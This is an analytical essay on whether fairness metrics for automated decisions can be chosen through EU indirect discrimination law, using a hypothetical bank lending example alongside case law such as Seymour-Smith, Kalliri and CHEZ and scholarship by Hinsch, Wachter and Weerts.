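Sharad Goel, a researcher on algorithmic fairness, is more sceptical. In the abstract of a talk posted under the title *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, he argues that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. Policy 2 shows how this could happen, because half of its extra borrowers in group B default. Goel doesn't think calibration is enough either, because a calibrated score provides little guarantee of equitable decisions.

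#### Hinsch on procedure and distribution

The philosopher Wilfried Hinsch rejects premise 1 more directly. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026), he argues that a fair procedure has to satisfy only one formal criterion, equal predictive values. For the bank, this means predictive parity, and also that refused applicants in both groups should be equally likely to default. Hinsch previously favoured error rates but now calls that view mistaken.

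Hinsch's main argument is that error rates start from the true outcome, which decision-makers don't know when they decide. A bank that knew whether an applicant would repay would not need a score. An honest airline passenger knows he isn't carrying a bomb, so he can work out his own risk of a false alarm from the false positive rate, but the security staff don't know whether he is carrying one. In lending, the bank may even be better than the applicant at predicting repayment.

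Hinsch adds that an estimate of someone's risk of being misjudged should use all the available evidence, including the system's prediction about them. Predictive values, unlike error rates, do this. Error rates can also be equal by coincidence, when differences in base rates cancel out differences in predictive values, so someone has to check the predictive values anyway.

The argument also has a practical motive. Hinsch expects that if several metrics were equally valid, companies certifying their own systems under the EU AI Act would go "fairness shopping" and pick whichever metric suited them commercially.

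Hinsch treats the claims of people harmed by an accurate system as a matter of distributive justice, which requires the burdens on individuals to be proportionate and the overall distribution in society to be just. A lender that looks only at credit history penalises young people who do not have one. A low rating for moving often also does more damage to someone on a low income than to a well-paid professional. Hinsch thinks philosophy cannot set the limit on such burdens, and leaves it to informed common sense and a fair political process.

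Hedden's coins are a problem for Hinsch as well, because the predictor has unequal predictive values (75 and 60 per cent) without treating anyone unfairly. The loan example raises a further difficulty:

| | Group A | Group B, Policy 1 | Group B, Policy 2 | Group B, Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants | 200 | 500 | 320 | 200 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 80 | 150 | 60 | 0 |
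| As a share of refused applicants | 40% | 30% | 19% | 0% |
| As a share of all applicants | 8% | 15% | 6% | 0% |

Under Policy 1, a refusal is more likely to be a mistake in group A than in group B, so group A has the stronger complaint on Hinsch's measure. (Hinsch allows differences within a tolerable range, so the policy might still pass.) But the bank wrongly refuses almost twice as many people in group B, even though both groups have the same number of applicants.

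Hinsch has a good reason to prefer the 40 and 30 per cent figures for deciding whether the bank has misjudged a particular refused applicant, but they are less helpful for finding out which group bears more of the bank's mistakes. This difference is close to Hellman's distinction between what to believe and what to do.

Hinsch's division between procedure and distribution matters less in a legal argument than it might in philosophy. The ban on indirect discrimination can apply even to an accurate rule that holds everyone to the same standard, and proportionality in the narrow sense resembles Hinsch's demand for proportionate burdens. Classifying error rates as a matter of distributive justice therefore does not make them legally irrelevant.

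Premise 1 survives these objections only in a weak form. Violating a metric is not a wrong in itself, but several metrics can reveal a claim that matters, depending on how the groups came to differ and what happens to the people affected. These claims may also be easier to reconcile than the metrics. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a criterion called Spanning, which is weaker than calibration but keeps some of its interesting properties. Unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equalised odds outside trivial cases.

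### Premise 2: whether a metric is a means

Whether a fairness metric can be a means to an end depends on how people use it. If it only helps to reveal a possible wrong, it seems odd to call it a means to anything.

A metric can be evidence of disadvantage, as when a rejected applicant points out that the bank approves a smaller share of group B than of group A. It can also be a way to compare systems, as when the bank checks whether the gap in true positive rates is smaller under Policy 1 or Policy 2. Or the bank can require its own system to satisfy the metric.

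Developers usually impose a fairness constraint during training. Training normally selects the version of a model that makes the smallest errors on past cases. The constraint limits the choice to versions that satisfy the chosen metric.

Fleisher observes that this practice assumes that satisfying the metric is sufficient for fairness, whereas using a metric to evaluate a finished system assumes that satisfying it is necessary. There are counterexamples to both assumptions. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) notes that an algorithm can treat everyone the same and still have unequal error rates, or treat people differently because of their group and still have equal error rates.

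Ferrara describes a similar case in which a model might favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so the two biases cancel out and the approval rates are equal. Fleisher's solution is to treat every metric as evidence whose value depends on the system and what people know about its setting.

Premise 2 is plausible only when the system is required to satisfy the metric. Suppose the bank tells its engineers to equalise true positive rates, and they produce Policy 2. The instruction changes who gets a loan, so it is part of how the bank lends, and a court can examine whether it is appropriate and necessary for the bank's aim. An applicant who cites approval rates in court doesn't change who gets a loan. The statistic may be well or badly chosen, but the bank doesn't have to justify it because it isn't a means to the bank's aim.

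A statistical test can provide evidence of discrimination without setting a legal requirement. Under the American "four-fifths rule", a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate is a warning sign of discrimination. In *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim note that computer scientists and practitioners often use the rule to measure whether a tool complies with the law, although it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. Policy 1 would fail because group B's approval rate is 62.5 per cent of group A's, while Policy 2 would pass with 85 per cent. Neither figure shows whether the bank has a good reason for its policy.

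Under the directives, a court would judge a "provision, criterion or practice". That is not quite the same as a requirement to satisfy a metric, because many different lending practices can satisfy the same metric. Policy 2 equalises true positive rates by lending to more people in group B. The bank could also equalise them by keeping Policy 1 for group B and rejecting about 133 high-band applicants in group A, which would help nobody in group B.

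A court is unlikely to treat these two policies alike. Weerts and colleagues point out that the Court of Justice has rejected this kind of levelling down as a remedy. In *Cresco*, an employer that had applied a discriminatory law on religious holidays could not restore equality simply by withdrawing the benefit from the workers who had it, but had to extend it to the others. In *Milkova*, the court said that the disadvantaged group must receive the same advantages as the favoured group until new measures restore equal treatment. Both policies would satisfy the metric, so the law must consider more than whether the metric is satisfied.

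A defender of premise 2 could define the candidates more narrowly, for instance as "equal true positive rates, achieved by approving more people in group B". But the candidates would then be lending policies, and the metric would be only part of their description. A lawful policy might not satisfy any standard metric exactly.

Suppose the bank approved 100 of the 300 middle-band applicants in group B. Group B's approval rate would be 60 per cent, and its true positive rate and PPV would both be about 83 per cent. None of these figures matches group A's, but a court could still decide that the compromise was justified. Premise 2 is therefore true of lending policies, and true of metrics only to the extent that the bank builds them into a policy.

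### Whether equality is an empty idea

Weerts and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which also affects premise 3. They argue that "equality" is empty until somebody specifies what makes two people alike. They find this problem in fairness metrics, in the techniques developers use to satisfy them, and in the law.

Each metric depends on an assumption about which differences between people matter. This is clearest in individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly, because whether a system meets that requirement depends on how the developer measures similarity.

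Some techniques rest on explicit assumptions. One, called massaging, changes the labels of borderline cases in the training data, on the assumption that discrimination is most likely there. Many others force a model to satisfy the chosen metric without any account of what caused the unfairness, and meeting the metric is then taken as proof that the bias has gone.

The Court of Justice has to decide who is comparable with whom, and Weerts and colleagues find that it has not explained consistently how it does so. They give the example of employers that ban visible religious symbols. If the court compares religious employees with non-religious ones, the ban doesn't seem to disadvantage religious people in general, since many of them wear none. If it compares employees whose religion requires particular clothing with everyone else, the ban excludes a clearly defined group. The choice of comparison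 can determine whether the discrimination is direct or indirect, and so how easily the employer can defend it.

If both fields have the same gap, using the law to choose a metric may just move the problem from the engineer to the judge. Weerts and colleagues also deny that the law works like a decision tree, with main rules that branch into exceptions. Its meaning changes over time, and judges consider each case as a whole. EU equality law has several purposes, such as recognising historical injustice, distributing valuable opportunities, protecting dignity and accommodating different ways of life. These purposes can call for different kinds of equality, which is one reason Weerts and colleagues think no single metric can amount to compliance.

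They advise developers to explain why a particular distribution of benefits and burdens is right in its context. The legal test could help developers order their reasons, even if it could never determine which metric to use.

The best answer to Weerts and colleagues is to accept that equality is empty, but argue that much of the justification test's content comes from the aim of the measure and the facts of the case. For example, the Federal Labour Court did not need a theory of equality to find that Bilka's pension rule gave nobody a reason to work on Saturdays.

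The law can give a definite answer in a particular case without being a decision tree. Weerts and colleagues themselves single out one firm rule, the duty to use a less discriminatory alternative where one would serve the aim.

This is a good defence of exclusion, because a court can reject a measure that does nothing for its aim without deciding what equality means. Selection is harder, because a court looking for a less discriminatory alternative must be able to tell which of two policies is less discriminatory. If it compares all applicants, Policy 2 still leaves group B 12 points behind group A, and only Policy 3 closes the gap. If it compares only applicants who would repay, Policy 2 already closes the gap, and Policy 3 puts group A 10 points behind group B.

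## Particular disadvantage: which disparity the law counts

The choice of comparison matters from the start of a case, because a claimant from group B has to show a particular disadvantage before the bank has to justify anything. If the claimant can show that disadvantage only by picking a fairness metric, premise 3 is doubtful.

The directives don't define a particular disadvantage in numbers. Judges have measured it by success rates (the share of each group that meets a condition), failure rates (the share that doesn't), or group shares (each group's share of the people who fail or succeed). Under Policy 1, the success rates are 80 per cent for group A and 50 per cent for group B, and the failure rates are 20 and 50 per cent. Group B makes up 71 per cent of the people the bank refuses.

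### Seymour-Smith: a gap of 8.5 points

Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez lost their jobs at different British employers in 1991, each after about 15 months. Neither could claim compensation for unfair dismissal because British law had required two years' continuous employment since 1985. They argued that fewer women than men could meet this condition. In 1985, 77.4 per cent of men in the workforce met it, compared with 68.9 per cent of women.

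The dispute reached the House of Lords, the United Kingdom's highest court at the time, which asked the European Court of Justice how large a gap had to be to count. The judgment in *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999) records three suggestions. The two women argued that anything more than a minimal difference should count if the statistics were reliable and covered a long period. The British government wanted to require a markedly different impact, and the European Commission proposed a test of statistical significance.

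The judges asked instead whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men could meet the condition, and said that the 1985 figures did not appear to show this. They added that a smaller gap might be enough if it persisted and stayed relatively constant over a long period, and left that for the national court to assess.

The judges also said the "best approach" to the statistics was to compare the proportions of men who could and could not meet the condition with the same proportions for women. Counting the people affected is not enough, because the count depends on how many men and women are in the workforce. But when the judges assessed the figures, they discussed only the success rates.

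Comparing failure rates as well as success rates could have made a difference in the House of Lords' *Regina v. Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Seymour Smith* (2000). Lord Slynn noted that, in proportion to their numbers, 89 women qualified for every 100 men. By the same data, 31.1 per cent of women and 22.6 per cent of men did not qualify. Lord Slynn gave this as a ratio of 3:2, although it is closer to 7:5. The gap is 8.5 percentage points either way, but it looks much bigger as a ratio of failure rates because most people qualified.

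By this stage, the parties agreed that the relevant year was 1991, when the women were dismissed. The gap had stayed between 7.1 and 8.8 points since 1985. Three of the five judges thought such a persistent gap was considerable, and two did not. Lord Nicholls, one of the three, described the figures as "in borderline country" and accepted that different minds might reach different conclusions.

Seymour-Smith and Perez lost anyway. The British government had introduced the rule to encourage employers to recruit. The Court of Justice accepted that aim as legitimate but warned that "mere generalisations" about recruitment would not justify the rule. Lord Nicholls thought the government had enough evidence to act reasonably, although its reports showed only that small percentages of employers might be put off hiring. He added that a lawful measure can become unlawful if it turns out not to work,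 so a government has to monitor the measure's effects, and more diligently if the disparity is large.

On this approach, Policy 1 clearly puts group B at a disadvantage, since its approval rates differ by 30 points. Policy 2 probably does too, even though it satisfies equal opportunity, because its 12-point gap is wider than the one on which the House of Lords split.

### Kalliri: a disadvantage without percentages

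Maria-Eleni Kalliri, who was 1.68 metres tall, could not apply to the Greek police school because it required a height of at least 1.70 metres. In *Kalliri* (2017), the European Court of Justice concluded that this rule put women very clearly at a disadvantage. The court cited no percentages and relied on the Greek court's finding that "a much larger number of women than men" are shorter than 1.70 metres.

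That is a comparison of how many people fail, which the same court had called insufficient in *Seymour-Smith*. Comparing success rates would have given the same answer here, because the population has about as many women as men and women are known to be shorter on average.

The Greek government argued that the rule helped the police work effectively. The judges accepted this aim but doubted that the rule was suitable or necessary. Some police work, such as traffic control, doesn't require much physical force, and shorter people don't necessarily lack the physical ability for the rest. Until 2003, the police had accepted women who were at least 1.65 metres tall, and the minimum for women in the Greek armed forces was 1.60 metres. Tests of physical ability would also achieve the aim and disadvantage women less. The rule was therefore not justified, subject to the Greek court's assessment.

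Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* collects many other phrases that the Court of Justice has used instead of a threshold, such as "considerably more" and, in the Roma discrimination case *CHEZ*, "far more persons". When the judges did rely on a figure, it was often a group share. Women made up at least 80 per cent of the people affected in *Moreno* and 87 per cent of the part-time staff in *Gerster*, and both were enough. In *Nolte*, an Advocate General thought that 60 per cent would probably be quite insufficient. Group B's 71 per cent share of refusals under Policy 1 falls between these figures, so the policy looks borderline by group shares, although it looks like an obvious case by success rates.

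### YS v NK: when the better-off group is affected

In *YS v NK* (2020), a retired man challenged Austrian legislation that reduced high pensions paid by state-controlled companies and stopped their agreed increases. He argued that this was indirect sex discrimination because most people with such large pensions were men. Like many earlier claims by women, his argument depended on group shares.

Advocate General Juliane Kokott observed that the rule affected more men because men were already better off economically. She advised that a lighter justification should be enough if a rule does not worsen an existing inequality. Her opinion did not bind the judges, but it suggests that two disparities of the same size may need different justifications.

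Kokott's approach could make Policy 3 easier for the bank to defend than its error rates suggest. Of the applicants who would repay, the policy approves 90 per cent in group A and 100 per cent in group B, roughly the 9:10 ratio that divided the House of Lords. If group A has historically been better off, the approach would require less from the bank than if the same gap disadvantaged group B. None of the standard metrics reflect this difference, because they give the same value if the two groups swap places.

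### Whether unequal error rates count

In all three cases, the comparison covered people whether or not they deserved the benefit. Calculating error rates requires an extra fact, which for the bank is whether each applicant would have repaid. Wachter and colleagues point out that the statistical tests in EU case law also work where there is no "ground truth", meaning no record of what the right decision would have been. Error-rate metrics cannot be used without that record. Even the bank can only estimate whether the people it refuses would have repaid, and a claimant has less information than the bank.

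However, the wording of the directives does not exclude error rates, and the Court of Justice allows claimants to establish indirect discrimination by any means. A true positive rate is also a success rate for a smaller pool of people. If a court compared only the applicants who would repay, the *Seymour-Smith* approach would produce the equal opportunity figures, which are 90 and 75 per cent under Policy 1.

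The court would have to decide which pool of people to compare. It normally looks at everyone the rule can affect. Wachter and colleagues cite *Voß*, where the Court of Justice rejected figures on part-time work in Berlin because the rule applied throughout Germany. They find the pool much harder to define for an online company. If Amazon advertises a job, the pool could be everyone in the world, everyone who applied, or only qualified applicants. Comparing only qualified applicants comes close to the equal opportunity metric.

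Error rates could help a claimant when a system makes more mistakes about one group, as a Dutch student alleged that exam-proctoring software did. They could also reveal problems that approval rates don't show. Under Policy 3, for example, the groups have equal approval rates, but all the refused applicants who would have repaid are in group A.

If a court insisted on error rates, though, claimants would have to accept the label before the bank had defended it (Wachter and colleagues have since criticised such metrics as "bias-preserving"). Under that approach, Kalliri would have had to prove that the height rule excluded more women than men among people fit for police work. The European Court of Justice did not require this. It found a disadvantage from height alone, and considered whether shorter people could do the job only when it assessed the government's justification.

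A claimant should therefore be able to use unequal error rates to support a claim, but should not need them. They seem more useful once the bank has to justify its policy, because it must then show that its score is related to repayment.

### Demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues want courts to have a standard set of statistics for automated decisions. They begin with two shares:

- D is the protected group's share of the people who are refused.
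- A is its share of the people who are accepted.

Demographic disparity exists if D is greater than A, and its size is D − A. Under Policy 1, the bank refuses 200 people in group A and 500 in group B, so D is 500/700, or 71.4 per cent. It approves 800 people in group A and 500 in group B, so A is 500/1,300, or 38.5 per cent. The disparity is 33.0 percentage points.

They contrast this with a test they call negative dominance, which they think judges have often applied without naming it. It requires the protected group to make up more than half of the people refused and less than half of those accepted. When the two groups are the same size, as women and men roughly are, the tests give the same answer. For minorities, negative dominance is much harder to prove.

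Suppose a company has 100 white and 10 Black employees, and a new rule disadvantages all 10 Black employees and 10 of the white ones. Black employees are not a majority of those affected, so there is no negative dominance, even though the rule affects every Black employee and only a tenth of the white ones. Wachter and colleagues object that this test would give minorities less protection precisely because they are minorities. They urge courts to use demographic disparity instead.

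The table below shows these measures for the loan policies and for the two-year rule in *Seymour-Smith*. The figures for the two-year rule are based on the 1985 workforce, which was 61 per cent male and 39 per cent female.

| | Two-year rule (women) | Policy 1 (group B) | Policy 2 (group B) | Policy 3 (group B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 68.9% | 50% | 68% | 80% |
| Success rate of the other group | 77.4% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
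| Gap in success rates | 8.5 points | 30 points | 12 points | 0 |
| Share of those who fail (D) | 46.8% | 71.4% | 61.5% | 50% |
| Share of those who succeed (A) | 36.3% | 38.5% | 45.9% | 50% |
| Demographic disparity (D − A) | 10.5 points | 33.0 points | 15.6 points | 0 |

In *Seymour-Smith*, women were a minority of the people who failed the two-year condition, so there was no negative dominance. There was demographic disparity, but that measure doesn't determine whether a difference of 10.5 points is enough to show particular disadvantage.

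### Conditional demographic disparity

An overall disparity can be misleading. Wachter and colleagues use the example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants. Most of the difference arose because women were more likely to apply to departments that rejected a large share of all applicants.

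Conditional demographic disparity deals with this in the same way as conditional demographic parity, but measures the size of the gap that remains. The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide the applicants into categories, such as the department they applied to.
2. Calculate D and A within each category.
3. Average the results, giving each category a weight equal to its share of all applicants.

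In the published data for six Berkeley departments, women made up 46 per cent of rejected applicants and 32 per cent of admitted ones. Conditioning on department changes these figures to 40 and 42 per cent, which leaves a slight disparity in women's favour.

For the loan example, suppose the bank divides applicants by type of employment contract. Under Policy 1, the results are:

| | Permanent contract | Temporary contract |
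|---|---|---|
| Group A: approved | 690 of 750 (92%) | 110 of 250 (44%) |
| Group B: approved | 368 of 400 (92%) | 132 of 600 (22%) |
| Group B's share of refused applicants | 35% | 77% |
| Group B's share of approved applicants | 35% | 55% |
| Disparity | 0 | 22.4 points |
| Share of all applicants | 57.5% | 42.5% |

The weighted average is 0.575 × 0 + 0.425 × 22.4, or 9.5 points. The gap shrinks by more than two-thirds from the original 33.0 points because group B has far more people on temporary contracts, and the bank refuses most temporary employees in both groups. But the average doesn't show that permanent employees have the same chance of a loan in both groups, while temporary employees in group B have only half the chance of those in group A. A court would probably want to see both rows.

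### Whether this is the Court's "gold standard"

Wachter and colleagues present conditional demographic disparity as matching a "gold standard" that the Court of Justice set in *Seymour-Smith*. There is some support for this in the judgment, where the Court recommended looking at both the people who meet a condition and the people who don't. Demographic disparity uses both groups. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the Court has not followed its own advice consistently. In *Gerster*, for example, it looked only at the disadvantaged group even though it had figures for the other one.

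However, the "best approach" compares success and failure rates within each sex, whereas D and A are group shares. The two methods always agree about whether there is a disparity, but not about how large it is. If q is group B's share of all applicants and a is the overall approval rate, then:

D − A = q(1 − q) × (gap in approval rates) / (a(1 − a))

For Policy 1, this gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 / (0.65 × 0.35), or 33.0 points, as before. Demographic disparity is zero exactly when approval rates are equal, so it detects violations of demographic parity, but its size also depends on q.

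Suppose only 100 of the 2,000 applicants belonged to group B, and the bank still approved 80 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B. Group B would make up 50 of the 430 refused applicants and 50 of the 1,570 approved ones, and the disparity would fall to 8.4 points even though nobody's chance of a loan had changed. If courts adopted a fixed threshold for D − A, minorities would again find it harder to prove a disadvantage, which was the objection to negative dominance. Wachter and colleagues don't propose a threshold, but a judge may well think 8.4 points is small. Reporting the approval rates alongside the disparity would avoid this problem and would be closer to what the European Court of Justice recommended.

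The conditional part has less support. In *Seymour-Smith*, the judges compared all the men and women in the workforce, without dividing them by occupation or anything else. Wachter and colleagues defend conditioning with a thought experiment in which an organisation divides people into categories by some attribute R, then selects the same percentage of each protected group within a category. They think this clearly satisfies the law because it treats the groups equally within each category. That is true only if R is an acceptable basis for treating people differently, which is often what the parties disagree about.

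### Who chooses what to condition on

The disparity in the same 2,000 decisions depends heavily on which attribute the bank conditions on. Under Policy 1, it is 33.0 points with no conditioning and 9.5 points when the bank conditions on contract type. If the bank conditions on score band instead, the disparity is zero, because Policy 1 treats everyone in the same band alike.

The problem is worst when the attribute is the one used by the rule that the claimant is challenging, because any rule applied consistently appears harmless when the comparison is limited to people who share that attribute. The Greek police school rejected all men and women shorter than 1.70 metres and applied no height bar to anyone else, so conditioning on height would have removed Kalliri's disadvantage. Weber von Hartz would have faced the same difficulty if a court had compared only employees who had not worked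 full time for 15 years.

Contract type raises a similar but less extreme issue. People on temporary contracts may be more likely to default, or employers in the area may be reluctant to give permanent jobs to people from group B, and the bank's score may carry that disadvantage into lending. By conditioning on contract type, the bank treats the part of the gap associated with it as explained before showing that using contract type is appropriate and necessary.

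Kamiran and colleagues first proposed the measure to separate illegal discrimination from "explainable" discrimination. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, used it to examine models they had trained under a demographic parity constraint on three standard datasets. The constraint performed differently on each, and they concluded that whether a system is legally fair depends on the case and its legal justification. A court would need that justification to know which attributes legitimately explain a gap.

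Wachter and colleagues anticipate much of this and answer that courts, rather than developers, should decide which attributes are reasonable to condition on and how much disparity is too much. They intend the measure to give both sides common evidence, not a yes-or-no verdict. An individual claimant would then not have to pay for a statistical study, and a company could not report only the metric that suits it.

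This is a good answer to the worry that a developer will settle a legal question in code, but it doesn't remove the circularity, because the judge still needs a view about what is justified to choose the attributes. This could be managed through the burden of proof. The claimant could rely on the unconditioned approval rates, and the bank would then have to defend each attribute that it says explains the gap. A 33.0-point disparity would then be enough to require a justification, and the bank could reduce it to 9.5 points only by showing why contract type should count.

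Premise 3 would then be only partly true. The claimant's first figure measures a departure from demographic parity, so the test does not start from a neutral position. But demographic parity only determines when the bank has to give reasons. If the reasons are good enough, the bank can keep its unequal approval rates.

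## Legitimate aim and suitability: what the system is for

To justify Policy 1, the bank first has to explain what the policy is for. The Court of Justice accepts most aims but expects evidence for them, and it rejects a few kinds.

### Which aims count

A business can rely on its own interests if it has a genuine need. In *WABE*, a German childcare company banned its staff from wearing visible religious, political or philosophical signs at work. The Court accepted neutrality towards customers as a legitimate aim but, as Tobler explains, required the company to show a genuine need for it, for instance by pointing to what parents wanted, rather than a mere desire to be neutral. Evidence that the company would suffer without the policy would carry particular weight.

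Public interests also qualify as legitimate aims. In *Comune di Gesturi*, the Court accepted the aims of helping young people enter a profession and keeping a balance between younger and older workers.

Saving money is not a legitimate aim on its own. The European Court of Justice's *Hill and Stapleton v Revenue Commissioners and Department of Finance* (1998) concerned Irish civil servants in a job-sharing scheme, whose employers gave them credit on the pay scale only for time worked. Soakell (2021) quotes the court's rule that an employer cannot justify discrimination "solely on the ground that avoidance of such discrimination would involve increased costs". Soakell also reports a later British Court of Appeal ruling that wanting only to save money is still no defence, but needing to balance the books may be, even though an employer could cut the same payment for either reason.

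Policy 2 would cost the bank 27,000, because it would lose an average of 150 on each of the 180 extra loans. If the bank objects that Policy 2 is more expensive, that sounds like the argument that failed in *Hill*. A court would be much more likely to accept a real business need if the bank justified avoiding the same loss by saying that it doesn't make loans on which it expects to lose money.

The European Court of Justice told the British government in *Seymour-Smith* that generalisations are not enough either. In *CHEZ*, an electricity company had put the meters in a mainly Roma district too high to reach, to prevent tampering. According to Tobler, the judges accepted the aims of preventing fraud, protecting people from injury and securing the supply. But the company had to establish that tampering had happened in that district, how common it was, and that there was still a major risk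 of it.

The company also had to prove that its practice rested only on objective factors unrelated to ethnic discrimination. A bank therefore couldn't defend Policy 1 by saying it wanted fewer customers from group B, even with good evidence that this would please its other customers.

The measure must then help to achieve the aim. German law used to ignore years an employee had worked before turning 25 when it set the notice period for dismissal. In *Kücükdeveci*, the German court said the rule was meant to give employers more flexibility in dismissing young workers, who could more reasonably be expected to move. But the rule would also shorten the notice of a 50-year-old who had joined the firm at 20, so the Court of Justice found it unsuitable.

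A defendant must also pursue its aim consistently. WABE strengthened its case by having asked another employee to take off a Christian cross. A bank that refuses middle-band applicants to limit defaults would have a weaker case if its managers regularly made exceptions for friends of existing customers.

### Whether an aim points to a metric

Suppose the bank could plausibly claim any of three aims: limiting defaults, not refusing people who would repay, or widening access to credit. The bank can measure each aim by a count that has a related fairness metric. The figures below combine both groups.

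| Aim | What the bank counts | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Related metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit defaults | Loans that end in default | 130 of 1,300 (10%) | 220 of 1,480 (14.9%) | 280 of 1,600 (17.5%) | Predictive parity |
| Don't refuse people who would repay | People who would repay but are refused | 230 of 1,400 (16.4%) | 140 of 1,400 (10%) | 80 of 1,400 (5.7%) | Equal opportunity |
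| Widen access to credit | Applicants who get a loan | 1,300 of 2,000 (65%) | 1,480 of 2,000 (74%) | 1,600 of 2,000 (80%) | Demographic parity |

The aims concern totals, whereas the metrics concern differences between groups. So although each aim leads to a different metric, which looks like what the argument for selection needs, the policy that satisfies the metric may not be the one that best serves the aim. If the bank wants to avoid refusing people who would repay, true positive rates are clearly relevant, and Policy 2 makes them equal. But Policy 3 serves the aim better, because it refuses 60 fewer people who would repay.

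Limiting defaults doesn't strictly require predictive parity either. A lender with only that aim would use one cut-off for everyone, and Hedden's two-rooms example shows that a single cut-off can produce unequal predictive values. A court can work out from the aim which rate to examine, but the reason for making that rate equal across groups must come from elsewhere, presumably the ban on discrimination.

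The suitability test barely narrows the choice. If the bank lent to everyone, 600 people would default, so even Policy 3 cuts defaults by more than half. A court that asked only whether a policy helps limit defaults would have to accept all three. It could reject a rule unrelated to repayment, such as refusing people based on the first letter of their surname.

The bank can also influence the result by how it words its aim. If the aim is to keep defaults to 10 per cent of loans, only Policy 1 qualifies. At a limit of 15 per cent, Policy 2 also qualifies, and at 18 per cent so does Policy 3. "Widening access to credit" is even more flexible. If it means lending to anyone who applies, the relevant metric is the approval rate, but if it means lending to people who can repay, the relevant metric is the true positive rate. If it means lending to people with permanent jobs, Policy 1 already approves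 92 per cent of them in both groups.

Hinsch worries that companies will choose whichever fairness metric suits them. If the law tied the metric to the system's aim, they could still do so by claiming an aim that calls for that metric.

There are some limits on a defendant's choice of aim. The Federal Labour Court did not simply accept Bilka's preference for full-time staff, and a bank with an automated system leaves more evidence of its aim than a department store does. The bank's engineers had to choose a label and a cut-off before the system could run, and a court can compare those choices with the aim that the bank's lawyers give later. Policy 1 approves only the band on which the bank expects a profit, so the bank would struggle to persuade a court that it was trying to widen access. This evidence makes it harder for a bank to invent an aim afterwards, but the bank can still choose a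 convenient one at the start.

### Accuracy as a justification

Many companies would probably justify their system more simply, by arguing that it predicts well. Hacker (2018), in *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence*, warned that the statistical basis of machine learning generally gives companies "a fast-track to justification". Martínez-Ramil (2022), in *Discriminatory algorithms. A proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim?*, analysed the Court's case law and a hypothetical recruitment tool, and agreed with earlier writers that most discriminatory outputs would pass the test.

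Finding reliable borrowers is a legitimate aim, and accurate predictions help achieve it. If one group repays more often, an accurate system will usually approve a larger share of its members.

Poe (2023) goes further in *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law*, treating accuracy as a measurable form of the objective assessment that the Court of Justice required in *Marschall*, a case about giving women priority for promotion. On this view, a metric that removes group differences without regard to base rates gives one group systematic preference, so a hiring system that counts as fair under that metric discriminates.

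But accuracy is no reason to prefer Policy 1 in the loan example, because all three policies make the right decision for 82 per cent of applicants. Approving more of the middle band replaces one kind of mistake with an equal number of the other kind. Accuracy is a good reason to use the score rather than a lottery. The bank prefers Policy 1 to Policy 2 because a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, and that reason concerns its aim rather than the accuracy of its decisions.

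The bank also has to show that its predictions are valid. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2022) argues in *Discriminatory AI and the Law* that a decision based on a prediction is suitable only if the prediction is valid, so discrimination law already contains an implicit standard for statistical methods. German data protection law explicitly requires scoring to use a scientifically recognised procedure and data that are demonstrably essential to the calculation. Von Ungern-Sternberg thinks that lawyers must decide how valid a prediction has to be and that they still need to develop detailed standards with data scientists.

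Even then, a high accuracy figure may mean only that the system reproduces the labels it was trained on. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, describes a British medical school that used a program to select students in the 1980s. The school had trained the program on earlier admissions decisions by staff who were biased against women and people with an immigrant background. The program reproduced their bias, and matching their decisions more accurately would not have made it fairer.

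### Amazon's recruitment model

Amazon's abandoned recruitment model shows why the kind of flaw in a label matters. The company had mostly hired men for technical jobs, and the model learned to penalise signs that an applicant was a woman, including attendance at an all-women's college. Amazon says it never used the model.

Weerts and colleagues point out that the model was not necessarily less accurate for women. They offer two possible explanations for the difference in past hiring. The hiring decisions may have been a poor measure of who would be good at the job, or there may really have been fewer suitable women, for example because people had discouraged women from technical careers.

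These explanations can fit the same records. Suppose a company hired 40 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants, and a model then learned to copy those decisions perfectly.

| | Men | Women, if the label mismeasures merit | Women, if the label is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Would do the job well | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Hired in the past and selected by the model | 40 | 20 | 20 |
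| Share of good candidates selected | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The model predicts the label perfectly in both cases, so it satisfies equalised odds and predictive parity. It violates demographic parity by the same amount in both cases. These records alone cannot show which explanation is true.

If the label mismeasures merit, the model serves the company's own aim badly, because it overlooks half of the good women. A court could therefore doubt that the model is suitable. A better label would also help the company find another 20 good candidates. *Fairness Accuracy Tradeoff Myth* similarly argues that fairer hiring algorithms can often predict better if developers measure the right thing.

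If the label is correct, the model is suitable because it finds every good candidate, even though it carries an earlier injustice into the company's hiring. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter and colleagues criticise fairness metrics for often addressing technical bias but ignoring the underlying causes of inequality. The suitability test has the same limitation. A court would have to consider those causes later, when it looks at alternatives and weighs the harm.

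Some labels have both problems. If the bank used to charge group B higher interest, it may have helped cause some of the defaults in its records, even though repayment looks like a plain fact.

A model's accuracy is no defence if a court decides that the model discriminates directly. Weerts and colleagues cite Adams-Prassl and colleagues, who question whether attending an all-women's college can be a neutral criterion.

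### Evidence that a deployed system is suitable

Developers usually measure accuracy on past cases kept out of the training data. Weerts and colleagues note that the result may not hold after deployment, because the system may face different people or conditions. If a recession cut the high band's repayment rate from 90 to 75 per cent, the bank would lose an average of 25 on each loan. Policy 1 would no longer select profitable borrowers, however well the score had performed in testing.

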